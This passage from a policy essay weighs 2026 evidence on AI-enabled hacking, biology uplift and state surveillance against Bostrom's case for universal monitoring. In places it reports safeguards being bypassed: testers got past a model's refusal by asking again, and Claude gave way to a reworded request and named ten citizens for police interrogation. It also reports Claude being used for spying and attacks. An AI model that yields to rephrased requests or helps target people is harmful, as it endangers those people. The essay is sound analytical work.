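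*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, covers attacks on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the "Elite" level.

### Efficiency and effectiveness

In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) argues that AI has made attackers more efficient but hardly more effective, especially at the top end. They can carry out more attacks faster, but AI has done little to help them reliably get into well-protected targets, avoid detection and produce the intended result. He argues this is because attackers depend on deception, which AI does poorly, while defenders depend on detection, which it does well.

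He applies this to three well-known cases. In 2025 an AI system topped the hacker rankings on a website that rewards people for finding security flaws, but apparently by finding many fairly simple ones. Later that year, Chinese government hackers had Claude do 80% to 90% of the work in attacks on about 30 targets, but most of the attacks failed. In early 2026, a small group used AI to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government, but needed more than 1,000 separate instructions to do it. A month earlier, hackers using traditional methods had stolen over 15 times as much.

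Later evidence contradicts part of what Maschmeyer wrote in April 2026. He thought that language models struggle to produce anything original, but the models in the Zero Energy test devised new techniques in run after run. The Russian group's self-rewriting software also suggests that AI can help attackers stay hidden. But nobody was hunting for intruders in the AISI test, so it provides little evidence of whether a model can deceive an alert defender.

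Maschmeyer's other prediction has held up better. He expects AI to help the least capable attackers most, and to hurt small organisations that can't afford good defences. If he is right, AI spreads the ability to attack poorly defended targets much more than the ability to cripple a country. Whitehouse (2026), the NCSC's chief technology officer, gives a similar picture from November in *CTO at NCSC Summary*. He describes attacks run by AI agents as fast and large in scale, but says the flaws they find are "low sophistication and well understood".

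### Biology

The trial by Hong and colleagues is still the most useful evidence on laboratory work. Its 153 novices completed the core tasks about equally often with and without AI. Earlier hands-on studies either had ten or fewer participants or were short. Hong and colleagues also registered their analysis plan before they knew which results came from which group, so they couldn't choose a method to suit the outcome.

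The trial could only have detected a large effect on completion. About 6.6% of the group without AI finished. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if AI raised the true rate to about 22%, more than three times as high. So the models of mid-2025 probably didn't improve a novice's chances of finishing dramatically, but the result can't rule out that they doubled them.

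AI companies have been more worried. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. He thought models were approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science degree in a subject other than biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

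The two assessments are closer than they seem. The trial's plausible range for a typical task went up to a 2.62-fold improvement, which includes a doubling but not a tripling. The trial also recruited novices, while Amodei had in mind somebody with a science degree. A company's private measurements are harder to check than a published trial, but Anthropic probably wouldn't run expensive filters against biological weapons if it didn't believe in the risk.

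Anthropic's September report lists biological misuse among the kinds of activity the company disrupted. This shows that some people are trying to use AI for this purpose, but not that they would have succeeded. Even a novice who completed every task in the trial would still be far from able to cause a pandemic, because the tasks imitated only part of the work.

### How soon everyone gets the same models

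The strongest hosted models have safeguards, so the warning time depends largely on how quickly open-weight models catch up. In July, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a leading hosted model from February on short hacking tasks and one from the previous November on the longer cyber ranges. It was also cheaper, at about $46 for a full attempt at a range compared with $85. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was less capable but cost only $1.19 per attempt. It sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past this just by asking again.

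A single figure for the lag can be misleading. In July, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test. That was only about three months after AISI first announced that a model had done so. But when the testers asked for working attacks on a web browser's software, Kimi K3 never achieved full control in 41 tasks, while the best hosted models did so in 20 of them on average.

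GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model able to beat Zero Energy would appear between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that hosted models made from April onwards, so such a model could take longer to appear.

Developers of open-weight models can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out. In October, AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing it. Moonshot did this by removing material about cyberattacks from the training. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model scored 90.5% on one hacking test before the change and 81% after it, compared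 with 33% for Kimi K3.

The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the public still received a far better hacking model than before. One advantage of this approach over training a model to refuse is that users can't reword a request to recover knowledge the model never acquired. But the new model evidently picked up most of its hacking skill some other way, perhaps from ordinary programming, and somebody with the weights could train it on the missing material. In late October, Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it released the weights, which it had promised to do by 4 November.

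### Many small harms or one catastrophe

AI has clearly spread the ability to do some kinds of harm. But the case for watching everyone requires harm on the scale of Bostrom's threshold, caused by so few people that only near-perfect monitoring would find them. The attackers in Anthropic's hacking cases stole data, spied on officials and demanded money, which is far below that scale.

Suppose AI led to 10,000 extra break-ins a year, each costing the victim $1 million. This would be a serious problem for the victims, but the $10 billion total would be less than 0.01% of the world's annual output, which is well over $100 trillion. Halving world output would take more than 50 million such break-ins every year for over a decade.

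Partial success is also much more useful against small harms than against large ones. A programme that repaired half the vulnerable networks would prevent roughly half the damage, without monitoring people who had done nothing suspicious.

A single hacking attack can do much more damage if it spreads by itself. In 2017 Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya against Ukraine, and it disabled companies around the world, causing an estimated $10 billion in damage, as much as all 10,000 break-ins in the example. An attack that shut down electricity or hospitals across a continent could also kill many people. Even so, halving world output would take thousands of attacks like NotPetya in a year, and defenders would probably have repaired the relevant flaws long before the last of them.

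Biology is different because one release of a contagious germ could in principle kill hundreds of millions of people. Evidence of uplift would therefore strengthen Bostrom's case most in biology, but that is also where the evidence is thinnest. Supporters of universal monitoring can't make up for this with the impressive hacking results, since a model that breaks into networks doesn't give its user practical laboratory skills.

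### Findings that would settle the question

A larger laboratory trial with current models would help most. It would need about 640 people, roughly four times as many as the first trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The fear that AI will enable disturbed loners to carry out attacks would look premature if participants still did no better with AI, but it would be hard to dismiss if a third of them succeeded. The trial should also include people with science degrees, because Amodei expects them to benefit first.

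Such trials would have to be quick. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate that the length of hacking task that leading models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year. Models may not improve as quickly at biology, but the results of a trial that takes a year to organise and publish could easily apply to models that few people still use.

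For hacking, AISI could repeat the Zero Energy test with a security team defending the network, and with novices and experts directing the models. If novices did as well as experts, skill would no longer be much of a barrier. If the defenders usually removed the models from the network, Maschmeyer's view of the most advanced attacks would still hold. Records of real attacks could then show whether a growing share of those who succeed against well-protected targets have no history of hacking.

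If an open-weight model beats the same hardened range by June 2027, defenders can expect no more than about seven months' notice of the next large jump. It would be just as useful to know how much it would cost outsiders to restore what Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro, if they can do it at all. If it costs a few hundred dollars, removing dangerous material will delay only the least determined attackers, but if it costs millions, developers could publish useful models without giving the most dangerous skills to everyone who buys a powerful computer.

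## Who holds the data, computing power and legal access to monitor

The argument's second premise is that AI won't spread the ability to monitor, because a few states and firms hold the data, computing power and legal access it requires. If AI did let newspapers, neighbourhood groups and small towns watch for attackers as well as a government can, the fear of attacks would give governments no special advantage. The evidence from 2026 supports the premise much better for data and legal access than for computing power.

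### What it costs to read everything

In Amodei's example, AI transcribes and interprets every conversation that Americans hold in public. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose a government wanted a model to read 10,000 tokens per person per day, or about 7,500 words, which is more than most people write in a day but less than many say. For 300 million people, that comes to about 1,100 trillion tokens a year.

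In 2025 OpenAI charged $0.10 per million tokens of input and $0.40 per million tokens of output for GPT-4.1 nano, one of its smallest models. At the input price, reading everything would cost about $110 million a year, or 37 cents per person. That is about 0.1% of the roughly $100 billion the United States spends on intelligence each year.

A small model would misinterpret many jokes, slang terms and hints, so a government might want to use a better one, or to watch people as well as read their words. The table shows how the cost changes, assuming that a stronger model costs $5 per million tokens and one frame of video uses 250 tokens.

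| Task, for 300 million people | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Small model reads 10,000 tokens per person per day | $110 million |
| Small model also writes a 200-token daily note on each person | $118 million |
| Small model reads everything, and the stronger model rereads the most suspicious 1% | $164 million |
| Stronger model reads everything | $5.5 billion |
| Small model watches 16 hours of video per person per day, at one frame per second | $158 billion |

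Reading text is cheap even with the stronger model, but analyzing continuous video costs over a thousand times as much. At about $526 per person, it costs nearly four times what Bostrom assumed for the whole High-tech Panopticon. For now, computing power is still too scarce to watch everybody on video, though not to read what they write. This barrier may not last, because simpler software could skip the hours when nothing happens, and prices keep falling.

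A government would probably not want to send its citizens' messages to a foreign company's hosted model, but it could run an open-weight model instead. The task in the table's first row requires reading about 35 million tokens per second. If one specialised chip running a small model could read 20,000 tokens per second, the government would need about 1,700 chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $52 million, plus buildings and electricity. The leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of such chips, but many fairly small countries could afford 1,700.

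Private citizens can afford the computing too, on a smaller scale. Reading 10,000 tokens a day from each of 1,000 people would cost $365 a year. An employer or a local political party could easily afford that, but would have difficulty getting the text.

### Phone companies, data brokers and AI companies

Mobile phone companies have some of the most complete data. A phone constantly connects to nearby masts, so its operator knows roughly where it is. The operator also knows whom the phone's owner calls and when. Most countries have only a few operators, so a government that can compel three or four companies to cooperate can follow nearly the whole adult population. No private group can do the same.

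Data held by brokers is much less exclusive, because they sell it. Many apps record their users' locations and pass them on to brokers, who combine them with other records and offer them to advertisers, investors and governments. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* collects press reports of what the American military has bought. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The database sometimes includes people's browsing history and the contents of their messages.

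Private buyers can use this market too. In 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, used commercially available location data from a dating app to report on a senior American priest, who resigned. But that report took far less data than tracking a city would.

AI also makes old data more revealing. Earlier software joined two sets of records by finding something they shared, such as a name or a phone number. A language model can join them by what people write and how they write it. Just Security cites studies in which AI agents matched anonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and identified some of the people in a set of published interviews, although the researchers had removed identifying details. An ordinary person could try this on public posts, so this ability does spread. But it helps most where there are many records to compare, and companies and governments hold the largest collections.

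AI companies are the newest holders of personal data, and theirs may be the most intimate. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. A personal agent, an AI system that does errands for its user, needs access to even more, such as the user's email, calendar and shopping accounts. An agent that manages someone's email can read a diagnosis sent there, whereas a phone company can tell only that the person called a clinic.

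Anthropic's account of the misuse it stopped shows how much a company can learn from its customers' requests. Its investigators saw that one user had asked for the starting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and they worked out that the user belonged to a Chinese state security bureau. The investigators were looking for abuse, but nothing technical would stop a less scrupulous company from studying customers who had done nothing wrong.

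Users may not know which company has their data. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, relaying almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Some contained sensitive information, including working login details tied to a Russian defence agency. If the allegation is right, an American company received data that Kimi's users thought they were giving only to a Chinese company.

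People can avoid some of this by running an open-weight model at home, but they can't as easily avoid having a phone.

### Data that escapes

Thieves also weaken the control that states and companies have over data. The Next Web notes that the two Chinese undergraduates in Anthropic's report took citizen records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. A French-speaking criminal with suspected links to ShinyHunters combined several stolen French databases, including about 400,000 records from a telephone or internet company, into a searchable service. The Russian spies took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority and got into people's live camera feeds.

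A state that gathers everyone's records in one place creates a very attractive target, and AI is making it easier to attack. Thieves could use the records for blackmail or fraud, or to find out where a particular person lives.

A stolen database usually covers only the period before the theft. It may show where somebody lived and what number they used in March, but a government connected to the phone network can also see whom they call tomorrow. To monitor people continuously, thieves would have to stay inside the network undetected. Spies sometimes manage this for months, but very few criminals or citizens could do it to every operator in a country.

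### Buying what a warrant would protect

Democracies have tried harder to limit legal access than to limit data or computing power. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and the police generally need a warrant from a judge to search a home. For decades the courts gave much less protection to information that people had handed to a third party, such as a bank or phone company.

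The Supreme Court limited that exception in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018. It held that the government needs a warrant, supported by probable cause, to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's past locations. The Court reasoned that such records show in detail where a person has been. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended the protection to much shorter periods, because even a brief record could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally.

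Federal agencies say these rulings apply when the government compels a company to produce records, but not when it buys them. To get one suspect's movements from a phone company, an agent has to explain to a judge why the records are likely to contain evidence of a crime. The agent needs only money to buy location data from a broker, and that data may include the movements of millions of people who aren't suspected of anything.

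Government purchases of data have also revived the kind of bulk collection that Congress tried to end. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress restricted the programme and later closed it. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, notes that a 2015 law banned bulk domestic collection under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and argues that buying data undermines the ban. The old programme covered only phone records, whereas the purchases include location, browsing, financial transaction and social media data.

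On 18 March 2026, Senator Ron Wyden asked the FBI's director, Kash Patel, to promise not to buy Americans' location data. According to FedScoop (2026), Patel replied under oath that the FBI "uses all tools" and buys "commercially available information" in ways consistent with the Constitution and federal law. The Washington Times (2026) treated this as an admission that the FBI buys location data, which would reverse what his predecessor, Christopher Wray, told Congress in 2023. Patel's words were less specific than that, but he did not rule out buying location data when asked.

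The NSA may be moving the same way. Wyden (2026) complained in *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance, Protect Americans' Rights* that Joshua Rudd, then the nominee to lead the agency, would not commit to its past policy of not buying or using Americans' location data.

Senator Tom Cotton defended the purchases by calling the data fair game, which is reasonable, since it would be odd if an advertiser could buy a record that the FBI couldn't. Patel also told the committee that the purchases had produced valuable intelligence. But the FBI, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people, and Uren (2026) writes in *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash* that the danger of the federal government abusing purchased data used to be theoretical and now feels more immediate.

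Nobody outside the government knows how much commercial data it buys. The Pentagon has acknowledged buying such data but hasn't disclosed how much. A 2024 policy requires intelligence agencies to take more care with "sensitive" commercial data, but it lets each agency decide which data are sensitive and doesn't specify that location tracking counts.

### The law that expired

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual court orders. A special court approved the general procedures once a year but didn't choose the targets, who numbered nearly 350,000 in 2025. When a target emailed or phoned an American, the agencies collected the American's side of the conversation too. The FBI could then search these communications for Americans by name without a warrant.

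Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* reports that the FBI used this power to run millions of searches for information about Americans. The court found the FBI's violations of the rules "persistent and widespread". Agents had searched for people arrested during protests and for political donors.

The number of searches then fell by 87%, from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, according to a report by the government's privacy oversight board summarised by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. The board also found that the FBI followed the most recent rules 98.5% of the time, and worried that agents had become too reluctant to make proper searches. This is good evidence that legal limits can restrain an agency that has the data and the computers. But the decline may have ended. Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*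 (2026) reports an increase from 5,518 to 7,413 in the latest year.

The count may also have missed some searches. FBI agents had a filtering tool that let them narrow a set of messages to particular people, including Americans, and at first they didn't record this as a separate search. The Justice Department later decided that it should count as one. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for tighter limits, cites press reports of a secret court opinion from March 2026. The opinion reportedly found that the FBI had kept using a similar tool without following the rules, and that the NSA and CIA had such tools too.

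Congress let the law expire in 2026. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Some of the lawmakers who withdrew their support had accepted the surveillance power but did not want Pulte to oversee it.

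The lapse of FISA Section 702 changed little at first. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the law lapsed automatically on 12 June, but existing court approvals remain valid until they run out. Sledge gives the final date as 17 March 2027. After that, without a new law, the government would generally have to apply to the court for each target separately and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It couldn't realistically do this for 350,000 people.

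Glenn Gerstell, the NSA's former chief lawyer, said the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk" but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could avoid (Michigan Public, 2026).

The renewal was still undecided in late November. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wanted it done by then because he expected the next Congress to pass a "very different" version. Reformers want the FBI to get a warrant before it searches the collected data for an American.

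Losing Section 702 wouldn't end warrantless collection. Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence gathering abroad, lets agencies collect communications in bulk without naming a target, and no court supervises this collection. Under one such programme, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. In June, Senators Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to prepare a new executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap that the law's expiry would leave. Congress can therefore take away legal access in the United States, but a president may be able to restore part of it by executive order.

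### How language models get around the rules

Just Security's second analysis argues that language models weaken three of the limits on what agencies may do with Americans' messages after collecting them. Its author works with the Brennan Center.

Agencies generally have to delete unreviewed messages after five years, unless a senior official agrees in writing that they serve an intelligence purpose. This rule worked partly because people could review and justify only so many messages. An AI model could write the justifications instead. Checking 100,000 of them at a minute each would take the official 208 eight-hour days, so the official would more likely approve them in batches.

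Another limit is that intelligence reports replace Americans' names with labels such as "USP1". An analyst who wants the name has to make a formal request, which leaves a record. A model that has read several reports might work out the person's identity from the context, giving the analyst the name, or a good guess at it, with no request on file.

The rules on searching have a similar weakness. They apply when somebody types in an American's name, email address or other identifier. An analyst could instead ask a model to identify people who seem to be organising a protest. Because the model searches by meaning, it could pick out a woman who never used the word "protest" in her messages, even though nobody typed her name. The official count of searches might then stay near 7,400 while agencies learned much more about many more people.

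These arguments are about what models make possible. The public can't know how often any of this happens, because the government hasn't disclosed how its agencies use language models on intercepted messages and the court's views on this are classified. Some of the damage looks repairable. For example, an agency could log every message a model opens instead of every name an analyst types. But the existing rules are all based on the already outdated assumption that a person does the reading.

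### One consultant in Mali

Evidence from Mali indicates that poorer states can also monitor a whole population. Anthropic found that a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, had used Claude to build a national surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for the country's intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks.

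The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice after they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and raise an alert when someone on a watch list enters a chosen area. It can also match people against the national biometric register. An officer who enters a phone number gets a dossier written by a language model.

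Malian law requires a court order before anyone can disclose some of these records. The platform's dossier writer originally included a step asking for a warrant, but the consultant removed it at the operator's request and let the system keep data indefinitely. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Mali's security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, so the people in those dossiers have good reason to be afraid.

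Anthropic banned the consultant. This stopped further engineering help, but the platform kept running because it uses local models on the service's own computers. Anthropic could have prevented the project if it had noticed early enough, but once the software existed, nobody outside Mali could switch it off.

Lakana 360 shows that engineering and computing for surveillance have become cheap. The consultant used Claude instead of a team of engineers, and the intelligence service needed enough computers to run a local model. Even if the model read 10,000 tokens a day for every SIM card, this would cost about $9 million a year at the $0.10 price, and writing dossiers only on selected people would cost far less. The state provided the connection to all three phone networks and the biometric register, and without a government client, a consultant with the same skills and AI would have had an empty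 database.

It also shows that "legal access" is a misleading term in some countries, because legal limits restrict access to data only where somebody can enforce them. The intelligence service gained access that the law had denied it.

### Chinese and Iranian security offices

For most of history, monitoring people took many staff. According to Just Security, a US Army programme during the Vietnam War used some 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights and anti-war groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 files per agent.

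Anthropic reports that a Chinese unit gathering intelligence on religious groups has shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets, both public figures and private citizens, included Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and members of the Falun Gong movement. Claude read sources in several languages and filled in a template for each person, with a section for anything that might give the state leverage over them. These files may have been much thinner than the army's, but a thin file may be enough to decide whom to investigate further.

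Other Chinese offices used Claude for routine police work. A municipal cyber police unit had it query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. In a linked case, a police academy student asked for help with a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first but complied when the student reworded the request, and it named ten private citizens for interrogation, close monitoring or interception before they could petition the authorities. A state security bureau wrote a manual to help its staff use AI in the same way.

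A Chinese operation against Uyghurs in Syria also shows why AI alone isn't enough. The operator spoke no Arabic, and used Claude to translate conversations as they happened and to draft messages in the local dialect. The operator looked in particular for people with relatives in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Anyone with a chatbot could find out that a person has relatives there, but only the Chinese state can threaten those relatives.

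Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it links to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts. At 50 tokens per tweet and $0.10 per million tokens, reading them all would cost less than a dollar. The other unit, in the city of Qom, used Claude for its engineering work. Its main product was a Firefox extension that looked like a tool for prayer times but collected people's identities from social networks.

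Both units fed data into a central system called Arman, where each person's file includes their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab marked "action". The units seem to have used AI for engineering and analysis that they would otherwise have had to hire people to do. Anthropic doesn't say that either unit replaced existing analysts.

These cases suggest that skilled labour used to be as important to monitoring as data, computing power and legal access, and AI is making that labour much cheaper. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. But cheaper surveillance can still reach new people. A police force that could afford to watch only a movement's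 leaders may now be able to watch everyone who goes to its meetings.

As with the hacking cases, Anthropic chose the most notable examples, and it is less sure who was behind some operations than others. It also says little about how well the systems work. A dossier can be full of mistakes, and the Malian platform may be bad at inferring secret meetings. But none of these groups used Anthropic's strongest models, so a government could probably do the same work with open-weight ones. Klein says some have already switched after Anthropic's safeguards got in their way.

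### Smaller groups that watch people

Some groups outside government have also begun to monitor people. Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operation collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. It also analysed nearly 52,000 private messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. It got many of these messages by having an AI pose as a real activist in conversations with his contacts.

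This was a serious intrusion, and a few years ago it would have needed a much larger staff. But the group could profile only people who posted publicly or people it tricked into talking. It had no phone records to help it find everyone else, and no police to send to anyone's home.

Private companies can also sell surveillance to governments that lack the skills to build it. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account used to develop a system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, apparently for Arabic-speaking government customers. Anthropic linked the account to S2T, an Israeli-Singaporean company, and said the system was still at the pilot stage. Such companies help more governments monitor their citizens but do little to help the citizens themselves.

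Citizens sometimes monitor the state. Reporters from the journalism network Forbidden Stories exposed S2T's methods in 2023, using a brochure from leaked Colombian military files. A well-known X account called "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher" collects footage of protests and censored news from China. AI could help such people search leaked documents and official records much faster, but they depend on leaks, volunteers and public records, while the state can demand the information it wants. The state can also use AI to monitor them, as Chinese police were doing when they used Claude to monitor the Teacher Li account.

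Monitoring is spreading to many more states, including poor ones, and to small offices within them, so the premise that it stays with a few needs correcting. Ordinary citizens still mostly can't do it because they lack continuous data about everybody and the power to act on it. Poor states are catching up with rich ones in their ability to monitor, but each state's advantage over its own people is probably growing.

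This leaves the wider argument largely intact, but power would concentrate in the security services of many countries rather than in a few governments that dominate the world. A dissident who fled abroad might then have to worry about more governments than before. Restricting the best AI models to a few trusted countries would do little to stop this concentration, since Mali's platform already runs without those models.

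### Tests due in 2027

The remaining court approvals under Section 702 end on 17 March 2027, which could provide a natural experiment if Congress hasn't renewed the law by then. If the agencies then collect much less, legal access is a scarce input that elected politicians control. If they make up the loss by buying more data and collecting more under Executive Order 12333, the law matters less than it seems. The public could tell which had happened only if Congress made the agencies publish how much data they buy and how many Americans it covers.

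The most useful evidence from poorer countries would be an independent inspection of Lakana 360 or a similar system, showing how many people it really covers, how often its dossiers are wrong and what it costs to run. If several other low-income states had working systems by the end of 2027, the claim that only a few can monitor would no longer hold. If Mali's system turned out to be mostly a good demonstration, that claim would look stronger.

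Researchers could test whether ordinary citizens are able to monitor people. They could recruit a few hundred volunteers in one city and give a separate team $10,000, an open-weight model and access to whatever data brokers will sell. The team would try to work out where each volunteer went, and whom they met, over a month. If it succeeded for most of them, money would be enough to monitor people, and states would have lost much of their advantage. If it could follow only the few who used apps that protected their data poorly, governments would still have an advantage because of their access to phone networks.

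## Whether monitoring would find the attackers who matter

Bostrom says that whether the police could stop a plot depends on how long it takes to prepare, how visible the preparation is and how much it differs from lawful activity. Hackers may need only hours to prepare, while someone making a pathogen may need months, but much of the work looks lawful in both cases.

### Hacking leaves little time

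Anthropic reports that a criminal linked to ShinyHunters used a stolen access token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another break-in, at a business software company, went from first access to mass theft within hours. If the police needed a day to get a warrant in cases like these, they would be too late to stop the theft.

Some preparation takes longer, such as the Chinese students' month-long search for new flaws in network equipment. But security researchers do the same work every day, and companies pay them for it. One of the ShinyHunters hackers claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies the group was extorting. Anyone watching this hacker look for flaws would have seen the same activity whether the hacker planned to report them or exploit them.

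A break-in is easier to recognise than an attacker. Hardly anyone has a good reason to copy a hospital's entire patient database at three in the morning, so the hospital can watch only its own computers and treat such copying as an attack without knowing who is behind it. Monitoring the likely targets of hacking therefore works better than monitoring the population, although many small organisations have nobody to do it.

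### Biology looks like biology

A biological attack should give the police more time. The attackers might order DNA, buy equipment and ask a chatbot for help, but they would be hard to tell apart from scientists.

Anthropic describes five cases where researchers used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons, but it doesn't assert that any of the researchers meant harm. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work could help doctors spot a dangerous natural strain early, or help somebody create a dangerous strain. In another, Claude drafted a complete grant application on poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anthropic's classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

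The context of a request sometimes reveals more than the request itself. Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The company investigated further partly because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. A classifier given only the scientific questions would have missed this.

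Scientists who help develop a weapon may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of people to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so reading their private letters would not have revealed a plot. A lone attacker knows the purpose but doesn't need to tell anyone. Anthropic concludes that it can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work of this kind.

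### One plotter in a million

Suppose 100 people in a country of 100 million are plotting mass murder, which is Bostrom's rate of one in a million. A monitoring system that flags 99% of the plotters and 0.1% of everyone else would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. A flagged person would then have roughly a one in a thousand chance of being a plotter.

Even to reach Bostrom's ratio of a hundred innocent people per plotter, the system could wrongly flag only about 10,000 people, or 1 in every 10,000 innocent people. That is a tenth of the error rate of the system in the example.

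The harm from a false alarm depends on what the government does next. If checking each of the 100,000 people took ten hours, about 560 full-time officers could get through the list in a year, and a country of that size could easily employ that many. Most of the people on the list might never find out they had been checked. If the government instead jailed everyone on the list, it would imprison about a thousand innocent people for each plotter.

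However, this assumes that the system judges each person once a year. A system meant to catch a hacker within hours would have to judge everybody at least daily. If it made the same share of mistakes each day, at random, it would wrongly flag about 31 million different people over a year.

### What a second check can do

A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. The table uses the same country and, except in its second row, the same first check. In the third row, the government adds a second check that is just as accurate and whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. For example, it might review laboratory purchases after reviewing messages. In the last row, an AI model reads each flagged person's file and clears 99% of the innocent people, but also 5% of the plotters.

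| System | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 100,000 | 1,010 |
| One check, wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 10,000 | 101 |
| Two unrelated checks | 98 | 100 | 1 |
| Two checks that make some of the same mistakes | 98 | 5,090 | 52 |
| One check, then AI review | 94 | 1,000 | 11 |

At $5 per million tokens, an AI model could review a million tokens about each of the 100,000 people for $500,000. This low cost is the best answer to the old objection that mass surveillance produces more false alarms than the police can handle, because that objection assumed that people would have to investigate each one.

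The fourth row shows why the third is too optimistic. Suppose 10,000 of the people flagged by the first check are vaccine researchers, security testers and others whose jobs resemble an attacker's work. If the second check wrongly flags half of them, it adds 5,000 false alarms, which makes the two checks much less useful than they look. A microbiologist who asks a chatbot about dangerous germs is also more likely than most people to order DNA and buy an incubator, so all three signals together may show little more than her profession. An AI reviewer that reads the same messages as the first system may also misinterpret the same joke.

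Requiring people to fail several checks also means missing more plotters. If three unrelated checks each caught 90% of plotters, and the police acted only on people who failed all three, they would catch 73%. The police could instead act on anyone who failed at least one check, but that would bring back the false alarms.

The plotters the system misses are also probably more skilled than those it catches. Anthropic observes that people who openly state malicious intent are often not very sophisticated. Suppose ten of the 100 plotters are skilled enough to succeed, and the system catches half of those ten and 99% of the other 90. Its operators could truthfully report that it catches 94% of plotters, but five of the ten who could carry out an attack would still be free.

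The 99% figure would be hard to confirm. The operators could measure false alarms by testing the system on ordinary people. But to be 95% sure that it missed no more than one plotter in a hundred, they would have to test it on about 300 real plotters and catch them all, and there have been far too few attempts at mass destruction for that. They could use actors or invented conversations instead, but real plotters might behave differently.

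### Phone records and Section 702

Two American programmes provide the best record of what large-scale surveillance has done against terrorists, and official reviewers reached very different conclusions about them.

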